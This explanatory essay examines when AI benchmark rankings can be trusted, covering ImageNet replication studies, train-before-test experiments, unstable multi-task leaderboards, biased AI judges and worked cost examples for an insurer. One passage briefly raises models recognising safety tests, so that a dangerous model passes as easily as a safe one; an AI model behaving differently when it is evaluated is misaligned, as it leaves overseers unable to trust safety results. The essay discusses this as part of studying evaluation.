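The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was the main test of image recognition in the 2010s. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but the ranking of models hardly changed. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet in almost everything except size. Its 1,000 categories are different from ImageNet's, and a program chose its images from the web by their captions, without human checking. Salaudeen and Hardt trained six well-known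 designs on it from scratch, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, with the same tuning budget for each. The best reached only about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, but the six ranked in the same order on both datasets.

There were only six designs, and they spanned a decade of rapid progress, so they were easier to rank than this month's leading models would be. However, the relative size of each improvement was also roughly the same on both datasets, which is harder to explain by the wide spacing alone.

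Simple arithmetic shows how a ranking can survive bad data. If a share *r* of the labels in a test with *k* categories is random, a model that gets a share *p* of the correctly labelled images right will score on average:

Score = (1 − *r*)*p* + *r* ÷ *k*

If 40% of the labels in an image test with 1,000 categories are assigned at random, a model with a true accuracy of 85% scores about 51%, and one with 80% scores about 48%. Both scores are far too low, but the better model still ranks higher. The gap has shrunk from 5 points to 3, so the evaluator needs more images to detect it. This assumes that the errors affect every model equally, whereas leaked answers affect some models more than others.

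### Equal preparation and a single task

Salaudeen and Hardt gave every design the same training data. Developers of language models choose their own data, and some models are trained on much more material that resembles the test than others. Hardt compares this to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that such differences may explain why one family of models seems better than another.

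Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured the effect with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the models as released, tau averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs. They then gave all the models the same practice material for each benchmark before testing them on it. Average tau rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of model pairs, and it improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

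This strongly supports the idea that unequal preparation disturbs rankings, but the evidence has limits. No model had more than 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Zhang and colleagues also dropped six benchmarks because of problems during the extra training, such as too many models failing to improve, and this may have made the method look better than it is. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a second method, which needs no separate practice material. It made the rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, agree much more closely, and it preserved the existing agreement between the rankings on GSM8K and a third test.

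Equal preparation also means the ranking shows which model would be best after further training. That suits a company that plans to adapt a model to its own work. But a company that will use a model as sold needs to know how it performs without further training, and the agreement for models as sold was only 0.52.

Another condition is that the benchmark covers one task. Many current benchmarks combine results from dozens of tasks, and Zhang and Hardt, in *Inherent Trade-Offs Between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found that the more the tasks disagree about which models are best, the more easily irrelevant changes alter the overall ranking. Even adding a weak model can do it. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on five tasks, and a weak model, C, joins A and B:

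| Model | Ranks without C | Average | Ranks with C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.4 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 |
| C | – | – | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 |

A led before C was added and B leads afterwards, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks would avoid this reversal, but Zhang and Hardt also found instability in benchmarks that average scores. Covering more kinds of work makes a benchmark more representative but its ranking less stable.

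Rankings also need a good enough grader. Evaluators increasingly use AI models as judges, and Hardt notes that these judges favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this with a few human grades. But when the new models are at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

### Choosing the best system or none

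Stanford AIMS Lab compares a benchmark that ranks models correctly to a compass, and one that establishes a level of performance to a certificate. On this view, defenders and critics of benchmarks often have different uses in mind. A benchmark used as a compass also needs evidence to support that use, because one that rewards the wrong thing can misdirect a whole field.

Someone deciding whether to use any system at all needs the certificate. Suppose an insurer wants AI to process simple claims. Each correct decision saves $4 of staff time and each mistake costs $20, so a system pays for itself only if its accuracy is above 20 ÷ 24, or 83.3%. The insurer looks up three systems on a public benchmark, then tries them on its own claims:

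| System | Public benchmark | Gain per claim at that accuracy | Insurer's own claims | Actual gain per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | $2.08 | 81% | −$0.56 |
| B | 88% | $1.12 | 76% | −$1.76 |
| C | 85% | $0.40 | 70% | −$3.20 |

The public ranking of the three systems carried over perfectly to the insurer, but the insurer would still lose money on every one of them. The ranking would have been enough to choose A if the insurer had already decided to buy one of the three. Regulators usually still have to decide whether any model is acceptable, since the safest model on a list may be too dangerous to release.

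### When a flawed result still helps

Manheim defends imperfect evaluations on broader grounds than Hardt does. He thinks it is a mistake either to trust evaluations or to ignore them. Policymakers have to make decisions, and for many of them the alternative to a flawed evaluation is no evidence. He argues that even a bad evaluation gives some information, especially to people who understand what it tested, and that the first piece of evidence on a question is the most valuable.

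Decision theory supports him as long as the reader knows the flaws. Such a reader can ignore a worthless result, so apart from the cost of getting it, the result can't be expected to do harm. A reader who doesn't know the flaws may act on the result and be worse off. In the previous section's example of an easy test, 95% of working tools pass, and so do 90% of tools that don't work. Half of all tools work, and a working tool gains the company $100,000, but a bad one now loses it $300,000. A manager who knows how easy the test is will reject the tool even if it passes, and will gain and lose nothing. A manager who takes a pass as proof will adopt it, for an expected result of 0.475 × $100,000 − 0.45 × $300,000, a loss of $87,500 that the manager would have avoided without the test.

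Knowing that a flaw exists may not be enough either. If a reader knows that leaks have added between 5 and 15 points to a score of 80%, the score without them would be between 65% and 75%. A buyer who needs 60% can decide from that range, but one who needs 70% can't. When a model may have recognised a safety test, readers often don't even know whether to adjust the result up or down. And if a dangerous model would have passed as easily as a safe one, the pass gives no information about whether the model is safe, however well the reader understands the problem.

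Manheim's argument is also weaker when the alternative to a flawed evaluation is a better one rather than nothing. A hospital that could run a small trial on its own patients, but skips it because a vendor has supplied a benchmark score, ends up with worse evidence than it could have had. Its managers may do this even if they know all the benchmark's faults, because the score is free and already available.
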